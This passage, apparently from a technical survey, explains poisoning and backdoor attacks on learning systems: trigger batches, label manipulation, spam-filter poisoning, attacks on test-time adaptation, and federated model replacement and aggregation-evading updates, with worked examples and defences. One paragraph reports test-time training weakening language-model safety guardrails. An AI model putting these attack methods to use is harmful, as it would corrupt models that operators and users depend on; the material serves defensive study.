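Pang and colleagues designed their attack to get past an operator who watches accuracy. Accuracy holds steady until one final update, whose data they call the "trigger batch".

The attacker uses the preparatory updates to move the parameters to values where the gradient on the trigger batch opposes the gradient on other images, meaning their dot product is negative. He alters the images in each preparatory batch so that part of the batch's gradient follows the clean batch's gradient, which keeps accuracy up, and the rest moves the parameters toward a more negative dot product.

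The drop to 27.66% came from a version in which the attacker altered gradients directly, as a participant in federated learning can. An attacker who can alter only the images does less damage. In Pang and colleagues' simulation of online learning, such an attacker could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range. Without preparation, a poisoned trigger batch lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 80.52%. After the most effective preparation, the trigger batch lowered it from 81.34% to 69.35%.

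After preparation, even an unaltered batch could act as a trigger. A clean batch that would normally have raised accuracy by 0.69 points lowered it by about 8 points. In that test, however, the preparation had already lowered accuracy by five points, which a careful operator might notice. The attack can also work when the attacker controls only part of each batch. Altering 10% of the images in each batch still lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, about half the drop from altering all of them. But the attacker must know the model's current parameters and which batch will come last.

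A model can also fail abruptly without any trigger. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied an attacker who leaves the inputs alone and changes only the labels. He replaces each true label with a mixture:

label = (1 − a) · true label + a · target label

He chooses a at each step, and larger changes cost him more. A number C sets how much more, and 1/C serves as the strength of the attack. If the batches are very large and the model is linear, the model ends up a fraction

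d = 1/(1 + C)

of the way from the correct weights to the attacker's target.

If an attacker wants to reverse every decision, his target weights are the correct ones with the opposite sign, and the model's weights end up as (1 − 2d) times the correct ones. At C = 1.5, d is 0.4 and the weights are 0.2 times their correct values. The scores are weak but still have the right sign, so every decision is right. At C = 0.9, d is about 0.53, the multiplier is slightly negative, and every decision is wrong. Accuracy drops from 100% to 0% as C falls below 1, although the weights change only a little at that point. The scores shrink well before then, so an operator who tracked the model's confidence as well as its accuracy would have some warning.

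Margiotta and colleagues found that small batches help the attacker, who can tailor the change to each example instead of choosing one that suits the batch on average. When the model learns from one example at a time, its average weights move halfway to the attacker's target at an attack strength of about a third. Accuracy also falls more gradually, because the weights fluctuate from step to step. In tests on handwritten digits and on photographs of cats and dogs, several kinds of network showed the same collapse in accuracy past a critical attack strength, though only the last layer was being trained in the larger networks.

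In these simulations, an attacker who looked only one step ahead did nearly as well as one who knew all the future data, whereas short-sighted attackers achieved little in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues described earlier. The results probably differ because Margiotta and colleagues tuned how much weight their attacker gave to the model's next state relative to the penalty for changing labels. In the linear case that weight was 50, so the attacker had good reason to change labels now for a lasting effect.

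The sharp threshold probably overstates the danger to a system that takes labels from many people. In the theory, the attacker can exaggerate labels beyond his target, and in most of it he can change every label in a batch. If he controls a share p of the labels and applies the same mixture to all of those, the model ends up a fraction p · a of the way to his target. Someone who can only choose between "spam" and "not spam" can't raise a above 1, so he would need more than half of the labels to move the model past the halfway point, as he did to make the running mean run away. He might need fewer if he picked the examples with the most influence.

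### Learning one task after another

The attacks described so far target streams in which each batch resembles the last. In continual learning, a model often learns a sequence of tasks, such as recognising one group of animals and then another, and may no longer have the old data when it moves on. An attacker who supplies a small part of the overall data can therefore supply all the data for one task.

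*Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who supplies the data for one task. He can't see the model or the data for any other task, and he doesn't know when the developer will use his contribution. He applies standard corruptions such as blur to his images and leaves the labels correct. In one variant he corrupts only half of the classes, so that the network learns to tell them from the rest by the corruption instead of by what the images show.

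The researchers trained image classifiers with two established methods, Learning without Forgetting and Elastic Weight Consolidation. Both limit forgetting without storing old examples. The first penalises changes to the network's earlier outputs, and the second penalises changes to its important weights. In the main tests, the network learned 50 classes of photograph in its first task and ten more in each of five further tasks. Poisoning one of the later tasks therefore corrupts a tenth of the 100 classes, but all the data the network sees during that task.

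When the network trained on all the data together, corrupting one group of classes did not affect accuracy on the others. When it learned the groups in sequence, as separate tasks, accuracy fell on tasks both before and after the poisoned one. Pawlak and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. Clean and poisoned examples update the weights together in joint training, whereas in sequential training only poisoned examples update them for a period, and the next task starts from the resulting weights. Many defences look for a small minority of odd examples, so they have little to detect when the whole task is poisoned.

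*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) examines when a learner of this type can still reach the right answer in the long run. It considers methods that fit each new task while penalising movement away from the previous weights, where the defender chooses the penalty. An attack counts as frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total, and as infrequent if that number stays below a fixed limit however long training continues. The paper also distinguishes poison that shifts the data on average from poison that only adds noise averaging to zero.

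No penalty can guarantee that the model converges on the best weights if attacks are frequent and shift the data, even when each attack is limited in size. The learner can't reliably tell such a shift from a legitimate change in the data. Frequent noise of unlimited size also rules out a guarantee, but the model can converge if the noise is limited. Hu and Duan prove that it can also converge under infrequent attacks of any size, provided that the learner compares each update with the previous one and rejects those that look poisoned.

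The running mean helps explain these results. An attacker who sends a constant 10% of the traffic is frequent and shifts the data, and he keeps the mean displaced by 0.11 for as long as he continues. The mean never converges on the right value, but it stays close to it. We therefore can't infer from the lack of a guarantee how much harm an attacker does. If he stops, honest data gradually remove the displacement, so an infrequent attack need not matter in the long run.

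However, an operator may not be able to wait for the long run. Pawlak and colleagues' sequences had only five or six tasks, each with new classes, and one poisoned task was enough to do lasting damage within them. Hu and Duan's categories are also hard to apply while a system is running, because an operator who finds five poisoned tasks among the first hundred can't know whether the poisoning has ended or will continue at a steady 5%.

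### Attacks on working spam filters

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations on small public datasets. Studies of spam filters come closest to field evidence, because spammers have an obvious reason to interfere with the filters.

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), by Blaine Nelson and colleagues, describes laboratory attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source filter in real use. In one attack, the attacker sends messages containing a whole dictionary of ordinary words. The recipient correctly marks them as spam, so the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail until the user gives up on it. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless. In a targeted version, the attacker guesses the words in a particular message, such as a competitor's bid, and sends spam containing them so that the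 filter will block that message when it arrives.

That 1% is well below the 5.5% to 15.2% of traffic that Kloft and Laskov's attacker needed. SpamBayes keeps a separate score for each word, and a single attack message can affect tens of thousands of these scores. Many of those words rarely occur in a given person's legitimate mail, so few legitimate messages correct their scores, whereas every legitimate request contributes to an average over all requests.

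The clearest public account of an attack on a deployed filter concerns Gmail, where spammers pushed in the opposite direction. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spam groups were reporting huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large-scale attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. These groups used the same method as the spammer in the one-word example, but on a scale that only an organised group with many accounts could manage.

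A count of attempts doesn't show how much spam got through, how many reports each attempt involved or how far the filter moved. Companies seldom publish such figures, which would help attackers, so the public record of poisoning in online systems is very thin. It also overrepresents clumsy attacks, because a sudden flood of false reports is easier to spot than a few hundred well-chosen ones, which could look like ordinary disagreement among customers about what is junk.

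## Models that adapt while answering

An online learner usually answers an input before learning from it, so an attacker's input can affect only later answers. Some models instead adjust to the inputs they have just received before answering them. An attacker's input to such a model can change the answer to someone else's input that arrives at the same time, so the attack doesn't need hundreds of updates.

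Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to a batch of unlabelled inputs, usually because they look different from its training data. Most research on it concerns image classifiers. Test-time training, which is more common with language models, takes a few gradient steps on a query before answering it. The system usually discards the change afterwards.

### How images in one batch affect each other

Suppose a company trained an image classifier on clear photographs, and a customer's cameras start sending foggy ones. The fog shifts the activations (the values the network's units produce), and the model makes more mistakes. Test-time adaptation is meant to correct for this without anyone labelling the foggy images.

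The simplest method uses batch normalisation, a type of layer found in many image networks. The layer rescales each activation z to

(z − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of that unit's activations and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. A static model uses values of μ and σ saved from training, so its output for one image doesn't depend on the others. An adapting model recalculates them from the batch it has just received. If fog raises every activation by 1, the batch mean also rises by 1, and subtracting it removes the effect of the fog.

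The drawback is that every image in the batch now affects how the model processes the others. Suppose honest activations have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker supplies 5% of the batch with images whose activation is 4. The batch mean becomes 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. The variance becomes 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 16 − 0.2² = 1.71, so the standard deviation is about 1.31. An honest activation of 0.5 now becomes (0.5 − 0.2) / 1.31, or about 0.23, and one of 0.1 becomes slightly negative. Many networks set negative values to zero in the next step, which erases that signal. Each change is small, but a network can have dozens of such layers, and the attacker can choose images that push many units in the desired direction.

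Many methods also take a gradient step. Tent, one of the best known, has no labels to learn from, so it uses entropy as its loss, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. With two classes, a 50–50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 prediction has 0.33. Reducing entropy makes the model more confident in its existing predictions, which helps only if most of them are right. The step changes a few parameters that all the images share, so a malicious image can affect a benign one through the dot product of their gradients, as in online learning.

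### An attacker who sees the whole batch

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) tested how much damage a few malicious images could do. Their attacker knows the model's current parameters and can see but not alter the benign images in the batch. In the main experiments, the attacker picks one benign image and tries to make the model give it a particular wrong label.

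ImageNet-C is a collection of photographs from 1,000 classes with added noise, blur, snow and other distortions. In batches of 200 of these images, ten malicious ones (5%) were enough for the attack to succeed in at least 92.8% of trials against each of the six adaptation methods. The attack was harder on a set of small images with only ten classes. It succeeded in about a quarter of trials when 5% of the batch was malicious, and needed 20% to succeed in more than 80% of trials.

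An attacker can also try to make the model less accurate for everyone. An attacker who controlled 10% of the ImageNet-C batch raised the error rate on benign images from 48% to 79% for the method that only recalculates batch statistics, and from 45% to 75% for Tent.

The attacker in these tests could use any malicious images, including ones that would look odd to an inspector. When Wu and colleagues allowed only almost invisible changes, the attacker needed about 32 images per batch for near-certain success, instead of 16.

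Their main defence mixes the batch statistics with those saved from training:

μ = τ · μ(training) + (1 − τ) · μ(batch)

The same rule applies to the variance. If τ is 0.6 in the worked example, and the training data had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the honest activation of 0.5 becomes about 0.37 instead of 0.23. But the model also loses some of its ability to adapt. If fog raises every activation by 1, subtracting the mixed mean removes only 0.4 of that increase.

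In the experiments, accuracy on distorted images began to fall only when τ passed 0.6. With τ at 0.6 and the last few layers using only training statistics, the success rate of attacks with 20 malicious images fell by about half, with almost no loss of accuracy. For models also trained on evasion examples, setting τ to 0.6 reduced the success rate to about 20%. Setting τ to 1 would stop any attack through the batch statistics, but Wu and colleagues found that adaptation methods lose their benefit without those statistics.

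Another defence, *MedBN* (2024), replaces the batch mean with the median. If the benign activations in the example follow a bell curve, the attacker moves the median to only about 0.07, compared with 0.2 for the mean. Raising the attacker's activations from 4 to 400 would move the mean to 20 but would not change the median.

### An attacker with realistic access

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that earlier work exaggerated the danger by assuming an attacker could see other users' images and the current parameters of a model that changes with every batch. A customer of a cloud service normally can't see either. Their attacker knows only the model's initial parameters, which may be public, and the answers to his own queries. He also has to attack while honest people are using the service, whereas one earlier attack submitted all its poisoned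 inputs before adaptation began.

Su and colleagues adapted the 2023 attack to these limits by having the attacker use some of their own images as stand-ins for the honest ones. They also designed two new attacks for the same conditions. The table gives the percentage of honest images that each of four adaptation methods misclassified, using heavily distorted images from ten classes. A static model misclassified 43.8% of them.

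| Method | No attack | 2023 attack with realistic access | Stronger of the two new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7 | 26.0 | 73.9 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 18.1 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 19.1 |

When the attacker had realistic access, the 2023 attack had little effect except on Tent, and even then the adapted model was far more accurate than the static one. The new attacks made Tent much worse than a model that never adapts, but they hardly affected CoTTA and ROID, which average their weights over many updates. On ImageNet-C, the static model got 82% of images wrong, and every adapted model did better even under attack. An operator who expects heavy distortion may therefore be better off with a carefully chosen adaptation method, despite the risk.

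Hiding the current parameters seems to explain little of the gap between the two papers' results. Su and colleagues had their attacker train a copy of the model to imitate the service's answers to his queries. Poison designed on that copy raised Tent's error to 73.9%, compared with 73.6% for poison designed on the real parameters. The gap more likely arises because their attacker can't see other people's images and so can't fit his poison to the batch it will land in, whereas the attacker in the 2023 paper could. Su and colleagues point out that fitting poison to a known batch measures how well an attacker can distort that batch's statistics, which may be weak evidence of whether he can corrupt what the model learns.

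The 92.8% is the success rate against one chosen image per batch, while the table shows errors across all honest images. The two papers also used different networks and levels of distortion, so we can't use the difference between their numbers to work out exactly how much each assumption matters.

Su and colleagues also tested which features make a method robust. They began with plain entropy reduction, which had an error rate of 73.9% under the stronger attack. Ignoring images the model was very unsure about cut this to 35.9%. Requiring consistent answers for altered copies of each image cut it to 20.1%, and averaging the weights over time brought it to 19.8%.

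This reassurance may not extend to targeted attacks. In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026), the attacker had similarly limited access and didn't know which adaptation method the service used. The attack aims to change the model's answer only for images that contain a trigger, as a backdoor does, but without tampering with the original training. On ImageNet-C, the model gave the attacker's label to 88% to 97% of images with the trigger, compared with about 0.1% or less without the attack. Its other predictions looked close to normal, so an operator without labels would have seen little sign of the attack.

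Median-based normalisation didn't help much in their tests: the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. Averaging the weights cut the success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the attack raised it to about 41%. The defence described in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) likewise protects against poison designed on a substitute model but fails against an attacker who takes the defence into account.

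However, the attack by Nguyen and Nguyen requires the trigger to be in the victim's image and the attacker's images to be in the same batch as that image. An attacker might meet the first condition by sticking a patch on an object that the victim's camera will photograph, such as a stop sign. But an attacker who can do that can also attempt evasion against a static model, so adaptation gives them less of an advantage than the attack's success rate suggests.

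### Language models that train on the query

Large language models generally normalise each token (a word or part of a word) separately, so one user's text doesn't affect another's through batch statistics. But text can still change the model through test-time training. In *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), the basic update is ordinary gradient descent on a loss that the system can calculate from the user's query without knowing the right answer.

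One suitable loss is the error in predicting the next token of the text the user has supplied. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) uses it to handle long documents. A standard language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text grows. The paper's model compares each token with only about the last 8,000. It stores information from earlier text in its weights by taking a gradient step after each block of about 1,000 tokens. With a context of 128,000 tokens, a version with 3 billion parameters ran 2.7 times as fast as a standard design and predicted text at least as well.

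The steps change only certain layers in the last quarter of the network. Tandon and colleagues put a fixed layer beside each of these so that the model keeps what it learned in its original training. They also simulate the steps during training and choose initial weights that work well after them.

Developers can sometimes do this with an existing model. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, added a similar mechanism to four released models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Their average scores on a test of long-context skills rose by 2.9 to 4.1 points. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) proposes training on text from the model itself, by taking gradient steps on its attempts at a problem before it gives a final answer.

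These updates can also disrupt behavior that developers deliberately trained into the model. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found that brief tuning on a user's own prompt can weaken safety training. In small-scale adaptation, the share of prompts answered harmfully at least once in ten tries rose from 4% to 17% on average, although the largest models barely changed.

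If the system adapts a separate copy for each query, a user's own text can't change the answers that other people get. But people often give a model text that someone else wrote. If a user asks the model to summarise a supplier's contract, and it trains on the contract as it reads, the supplier has some influence over the weights that produce the summary.

### What resetting can and can't prevent

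Resetting a model discards its update and restores the original parameters. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), for example, the weights return to their starting values after each document. The reset removes an attacker's change immediately, rather than gradually as legitimate data arrive, so the change can't accumulate or reach anyone who uses the model later.

Resetting a model can't undo an answer it has already given. One method tested by Wu and colleagues only recalculates batch statistics and carries nothing from one batch to the next, so it effectively resets every time. It was also the easiest to attack. When 5% of the batch was malicious, the attack succeeded 99.5% of the time on ImageNet-C, compared with 92.8% to 98.7% for the other five methods. This was partly because the attack targeted only the batch statistics, and the other methods' gradient steps interfered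 with it slightly. The harmful answers counted by Antonelli and colleagues also came from models that returned to their original weights after each query.

Resetting also makes testing before release less informative than it looks. The operator can test the checkpoint that the model returns to, but the weights that produce an answer exist only for that batch or query, so they have not been tested.

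Resets are more useful for methods that carry their updates forward, and they protect against other failures as well as attacks. On a set of images with 100 classes, Su and colleagues found that Tent's error rate reached 60% without any attack, compared with 46% for the static model, probably because Tent kept reinforcing its own mistakes. They also tried a partial reset that gives each weight a 1% chance of returning to its original value. Used alone, it held the error rate under their stronger attack to about 51%, but it gave no further benefit when combined with the other protections. A full reset after every batch would make the model relearn the effect of the fog each time.

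To prevent harm within a batch, an operator has to control whose inputs share it. Some methods adapt to each image separately, so one person's image can't affect another's, but Wu and colleagues note that these methods usually perform worse because a single image contains less information about the new conditions than a batch does. An operator could instead give each customer separate batches and a separate copy of the adapted weights. That would work well for a factory that sends pictures only from its own cameras, but much less well for a social network that sends in its users' uploads for moderation, because an attacker could upload images there.

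## Federated learning: participants who submit model updates

In federated learning, many devices or organisations train one shared model. Each trains on private data that stays on its own machines and sends the operator only the resulting parameter changes. Outsiders therefore calculate the changes, whereas a mail provider's own software does so when a customer reports a message as legitimate. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists uses of federated learning that include next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri and credit risk prediction at the Chinese bank WeBank.

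### A round of federated averaging

The usual procedure, federated averaging, runs in rounds. The server picks m participants and sends them the current parameters θ(t). Each participant trains this copy on its own data by ordinary gradient descent, then sends back the difference Δ between the parameters it ended with and the ones it received. The server adds the average difference to the shared model:

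θ(t+1) = θ(t) + (Δ1 + Δ2 + … + Δm) / m

The next round starts from the new parameters, usually with different participants. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues point out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that training continues while the model is in service, so a malicious participant can wait for the server to pick it.

The server can't inspect the data behind an update or verify that the participant trained on any data at all. An attacker can therefore either poison the data on a device and let the app train normally, or take control of the device and write the update himself. Researchers call the second attack model poisoning.

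An attacker who writes his own model update has more freedom than one who can only poison his training data, because data can produce only certain gradients. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but an attacker who writes the update can submit any number instead.

### Scaling up one participant's update

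Suppose ten participants train a model with one parameter by averaging their changes to it. The model is nearly finished, so the honest changes are close to zero. One of the ten is an attacker who wants to move the parameter by 2. If he submits 2, the average is only about 0.2, and later rounds of honest training will probably undo it. If he submits 20, the average is about 2, so the parameter moves as far as he wants in one round.

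In the attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues call model replacement, the attacker trains a backdoored model X on his own machine and submits m · (X − θ(t)), where θ(t) is the current shared model and m is the number of updates being averaged. Averaging divides this submission by m, and the other participants' changes nearly cancel out, so the shared model becomes approximately X.

"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" tested its attack on an image classifier and on a word predictor trained on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, with each user treated as a participant. One backdoor made the classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds. Another made the word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". When the server picked a single attacker in a single round, accuracy on the backdoor task immediately rose to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. Attackers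 who only poisoned their training data couldn't plant the backdoor in one round.

Honest updates then gradually removed the backdoor. Backdoors with rare triggers tended to last longer, as with the odd phrase in the spam filter, because participants training the word predictor update the numbers that represent a word only if it occurs in their own data. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) exploits the same weakness by planting backdoors on unusual inputs that honest participants seldom have.

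An attacker who controlled eight of the roughly 80,000 Reddit participants achieved an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. The server picked 100 participants per round, so it would have picked one of the attacker's eight only about once in those 100 rounds. An attacker who could only poison data would have needed either 400 participants or about 2,000; the paper gives both figures.

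Changing the weights in the average doesn't solve the problem. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one participant can dictate the result of any linear average. Suppose the server multiplies each change Δi by a fixed weight λi, none of them zero, and adds up the results. An attacker who wants the total to be u submits

(u − the weighted sum of everyone else's changes) / λ(attacker)

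If there are ten equally weighted participants and the honest changes to a parameter add up to 0.5, the attacker can move it by exactly 2 by submitting 20 − 0.5 = 19.5. This precision requires knowing the other participants' changes, as the proof assumes, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only an approximation.

Servers often weight participants by how much data they report having, which can make the attack easier. Suppose nine honest participants have 100 examples each, and the attacker claims to have 900. He then has half the total weight and needs to submit an update of only 4.

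In *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020) found a similar weakness in a shared anomaly detector. Each of 247 computers counted how often one program launched another, and the server added up the counts to learn which launches were rare and therefore suspicious. One computer could make a suspicious pair of programs look normal to the whole network after one update by reporting invented launches. Some pairs needed a few hundred or a few thousand invented launches, while the average computer reported about 91,000 launches and one reported 5.6 million.

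Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that participants report frequencies instead of counts, so that each has equal influence. But as *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) points out, equal influence lets an attacker who can create enough fake participants, known as sybils, overpower any number of honest ones.

### Clipping each update

A server can limit the damage by clipping, which means shrinking any update that is larger than a set size. An update's size is usually the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. In the one-parameter example, a limit of 1 shrinks the attacker's update from 20 to 1, which moves the model by 0.1. The attacker now needs at least 20 rounds to move it by 2, and the server has to pick him in each one.

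Honest participants may stop the attacker from moving the parameter by 2. Suppose that each of the nine undoes a tenth of the displacement whenever it trains. When the parameter is 1.11 away from its proper value, their changes add up to −1 and cancel his. He can hold the parameter there but can't move it any further. If their data hardly affect that parameter, however, only the clipping limit constrains his changes.

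Clipping is also weaker in a large model than the one-parameter example suggests. Suppose a model has a million parameters and nine honest participants submit changes of size 1 in random directions. Along any one direction, these changes typically move the model by about 0.0003, because their effects are spread over all the parameters and largely cancel. An attacker who is also limited to size 1 can put the entire change into one direction and move the model by 0.1 along it. He has no reason to submit a larger change, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe a version of their attack that scales the backdoored update up to the maximum size a detector permits.

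### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Another approach, called Byzantine-robust aggregation, is to compare the updates with one another and discount those that stand out. A Byzantine machine is one that may behave in any way, through malice or malfunction.

Suppose seven participants submit changes to one parameter. Five are honest and submit −0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.3, which average 0.5. The other two are malicious and both submit −20, which lowers the plain average of all seven to −5.36.

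To find the median, the server sorts the changes and takes the middle value. With the two values of −20 at the bottom, the median is 0.3. In a model with many parameters, the server repeats this for each parameter separately.

The trimmed mean also handles each parameter separately. The server discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. If it discards two from each end, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 remain, and their average is 0.2.

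Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates and picks one. If there are n participants and at most f are malicious, the server scores each update by adding up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it, then picks the update with the lowest score. Here n is 7 and f is 2, so each score uses the three closest updates. The update 0.3 is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 away from its three closest neighbours, so it scores 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.38. No other update scores lower, and −20 scores more than 800, so Krum picks 0.3.

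The server must look only at each update's close neighbours, because two attackers working together could defeat a rule that picked the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One would submit an update extreme enough to drag the average of all the updates far away, and the other would submit that average. The server would then pick the average, because it always has the smallest total squared distance.

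Krum's guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 participants when f of them are malicious. It also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution and vary little compared with the size of the true gradient. For seven participants, two of them malicious, the formula in the proof requires the standard deviation of honest updates to be below about a seventh of the gradient's size, but in this example it is about as large as the average. The condition is especially likely to fail near the end of training, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero while participants' data remain different.

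### Attacks built to pass the rules

Two attackers who know that the server uses Krum could both submit −0.1 instead of −20. This is less extreme than one of the honest changes. Each attacker now has an identical neighbour at distance zero, and the next two are 0.1 and 0.4 away. The squared distances add up to a score of 0.17, while the best honest score is 0.27. Krum picks the lowest score, so it chooses −0.1 and the parameter moves in the wrong direction.

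| Rule | Both attackers submit −20 | Both attackers submit −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −5.36 | 0.33 |
| Median | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.2 | 0.23 |
| Krum | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The median can fail in the same way. In an example from *Fall of Empires* (2019), three honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 average 0.1, but adding two malicious gradients of −4 and −2 makes the median of all five −0.1. An honest participant submitted that value, so the server could not identify it as malicious from the value alone.

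Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turned this idea into a general attack. In each round, the attacker works out which way the shared model would move without the attack, then designs updates to push it as far as possible in the opposite direction, given the server's rule for combining updates. Small deviations can be enough because they add up over many rounds. When the server used Krum to train a neural network on handwritten digits, the attack raised the error rate from 11% to 75%.

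These results are consistent with the mathematical guarantees for the median and the trimmed mean. The guarantees describe how quickly the error shrinks as the amount of data grows but ignore constant factors, so a model that makes many times more mistakes can still satisfy them.

Fang and colleagues also tried a defence in which the server tests each update on a validation dataset and removes those that lead to a large loss. It worked against attacks designed for the trimmed mean but not against those designed for Krum. The server also needs suitable data of its own, which may be hard to get if the operator chose federated learning because the data are private.

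Robust aggregation rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared them on small photographs, with 1,000 participants whose data differed widely. Plain averaging, clipping and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6% accuracy. The median reached 84.2%, but Krum reached only 46.9%, presumably because it discards every update but one. Discarding the other updates also helps an attacker who is planting a backdoor, because he doesn't have to scale up his update if Krum picks it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack more effective.

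All these rules treat unusual updates as suspicious, but federated learning is useful largely because participants have unusual data. Kirichenko and colleagues couldn't use outlier detection on their 247 computers because the honest ones were too different from one another. Comparing each computer with its own past reports worked better, although it missed attacks that needed only a few hundred fake launches.

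### How many participants an attacker can control

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most of this research exaggerates the danger. Earlier work on attacks that aim to lower overall accuracy typically simulated 50 to 100 participants and let the attacker control 20% to 50% of them. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a 25% share would need to control 250 million phones.

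They consider it realistic for an attacker to control at most 0.1% of participants if he only poisons data, and at most 0.01% if he writes his own updates. To write his own updates, he has to break into each device, avoid anti-malware checks, and keep his code working as the app changes. Buying phones instead would cost about $25 each. They add that a team capable of this could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

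At those shares, attacks on plain averaging did limited damage. On the small photographs, data poisoning lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning lowered it to 82.9%. On a dataset of shopping records, model poisoning lowered accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. The paper's figures for handwritten characters conflict, since the introduction reports a 10-point drop from model poisoning and the results show a drop of about 2 points. When the server clipped updates or used the trimmed mean or a variant of Krum that averages several updates, most attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point, even at a share of 1%.

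These figures for plain averaging are the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. In the test on handwritten characters, the server picked 50 of 34,000 participants per round for 500 rounds. If 0.01% of participants were malicious, one would be picked about once every 200 rounds. According to the paper, one malicious update is enough to stop a plainly averaged model from learning further, but by then the model may have come close to its best accuracy. The results therefore apply to an operator who keeps every checkpoint and can tell which one was best, but not to one who automatically sends the newest model to users.

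The results for clipping are better evidence for their view. In a test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of participants writing malicious updates, clipping kept the loss of accuracy below 5%, and the other two rules prevented any loss. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) reached a similar conclusion about data poisoning, which reduced accuracy by less than 0.2% when fewer than 5% of participants had poisoned data.

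Critics mostly dispute how hard it is to gain control of participants. *MPAF* (2022) argues that an attacker doesn't need real phones, because free software can emulate many on one computer. Shejwalkar and colleagues explicitly assume that the operator can keep fake participants out, and say that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before using federated learning. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) describes an attacker who combines both approaches, breaking into a few real devices and using their data to generate convincing data for many fake participants.

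An attacker may also be able to afford a small share of a large system. For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. A criminal who wants money probably has better uses for that sum, as Shejwalkar and colleagues argue, but a government might think it worth spending to influence what a billion keyboards suggest.

They studied only attacks on overall accuracy, which is the most important limit on their conclusion. The eight Reddit participants who planted a word-prediction backdoor also made up about 0.01% of the total. A share too small to do much general damage can therefore be enough for a targeted attack, although that test used plain averaging and the backdoor might not have survived clipping.

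Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, reassessed both kinds of attack against a server that simply averaged the updates and had no defence. They varied participants' data, computing power and connections, and let the server choose participants at random. If a server picks 10 of 100 participants per round, they calculate that an attacker would have to control 71 of the 100 to be 99% sure that at least four of those are picked in a given round. Several attacks that looked strong in idealised tests became unreliable, or lowered the model's ordinary accuracy enough to draw attention.

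They also found, unlike Bagdasaryan and colleagues, that scaling up updates can noticeably reduce ordinary accuracy, and they conclude that a stealthy attacker would avoid scaling. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) likewise calls model replacement less realistic than submitting backdoored updates over many rounds.

Researchers disagree about what share of participants an attacker could realistically control. Chen and colleagues use 1% to 10%, which is 100 to 1,000 times what Shejwalkar and colleagues allow for model poisoning. Some of the difference comes from system size, since one malicious participant in 100 is already 1%. Operators would do better to estimate how many participants an attacker could control in their own systems and how often the server would pick them.

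Operators also can't assume that their software includes a robust rule. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed, 11 listed no defence against poisoning. Most did offer differential privacy, which usually clips updates and adds noise to protect participants' data. This may also limit an attacker.

### Secure aggregation

Clipping and all three robust rules require the server to examine each update. Many operators would prefer to avoid this because an update can reveal something about the data used to compute it. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server compute the sum of the updates without access to any individual update.

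A common design uses masks that cancel out. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carl want to submit changes of 0.1, −0.2 and 20. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Ana and Ben choose 5, Ana and Carl choose 3, and Ben and Carl choose 8. They send the server these totals:

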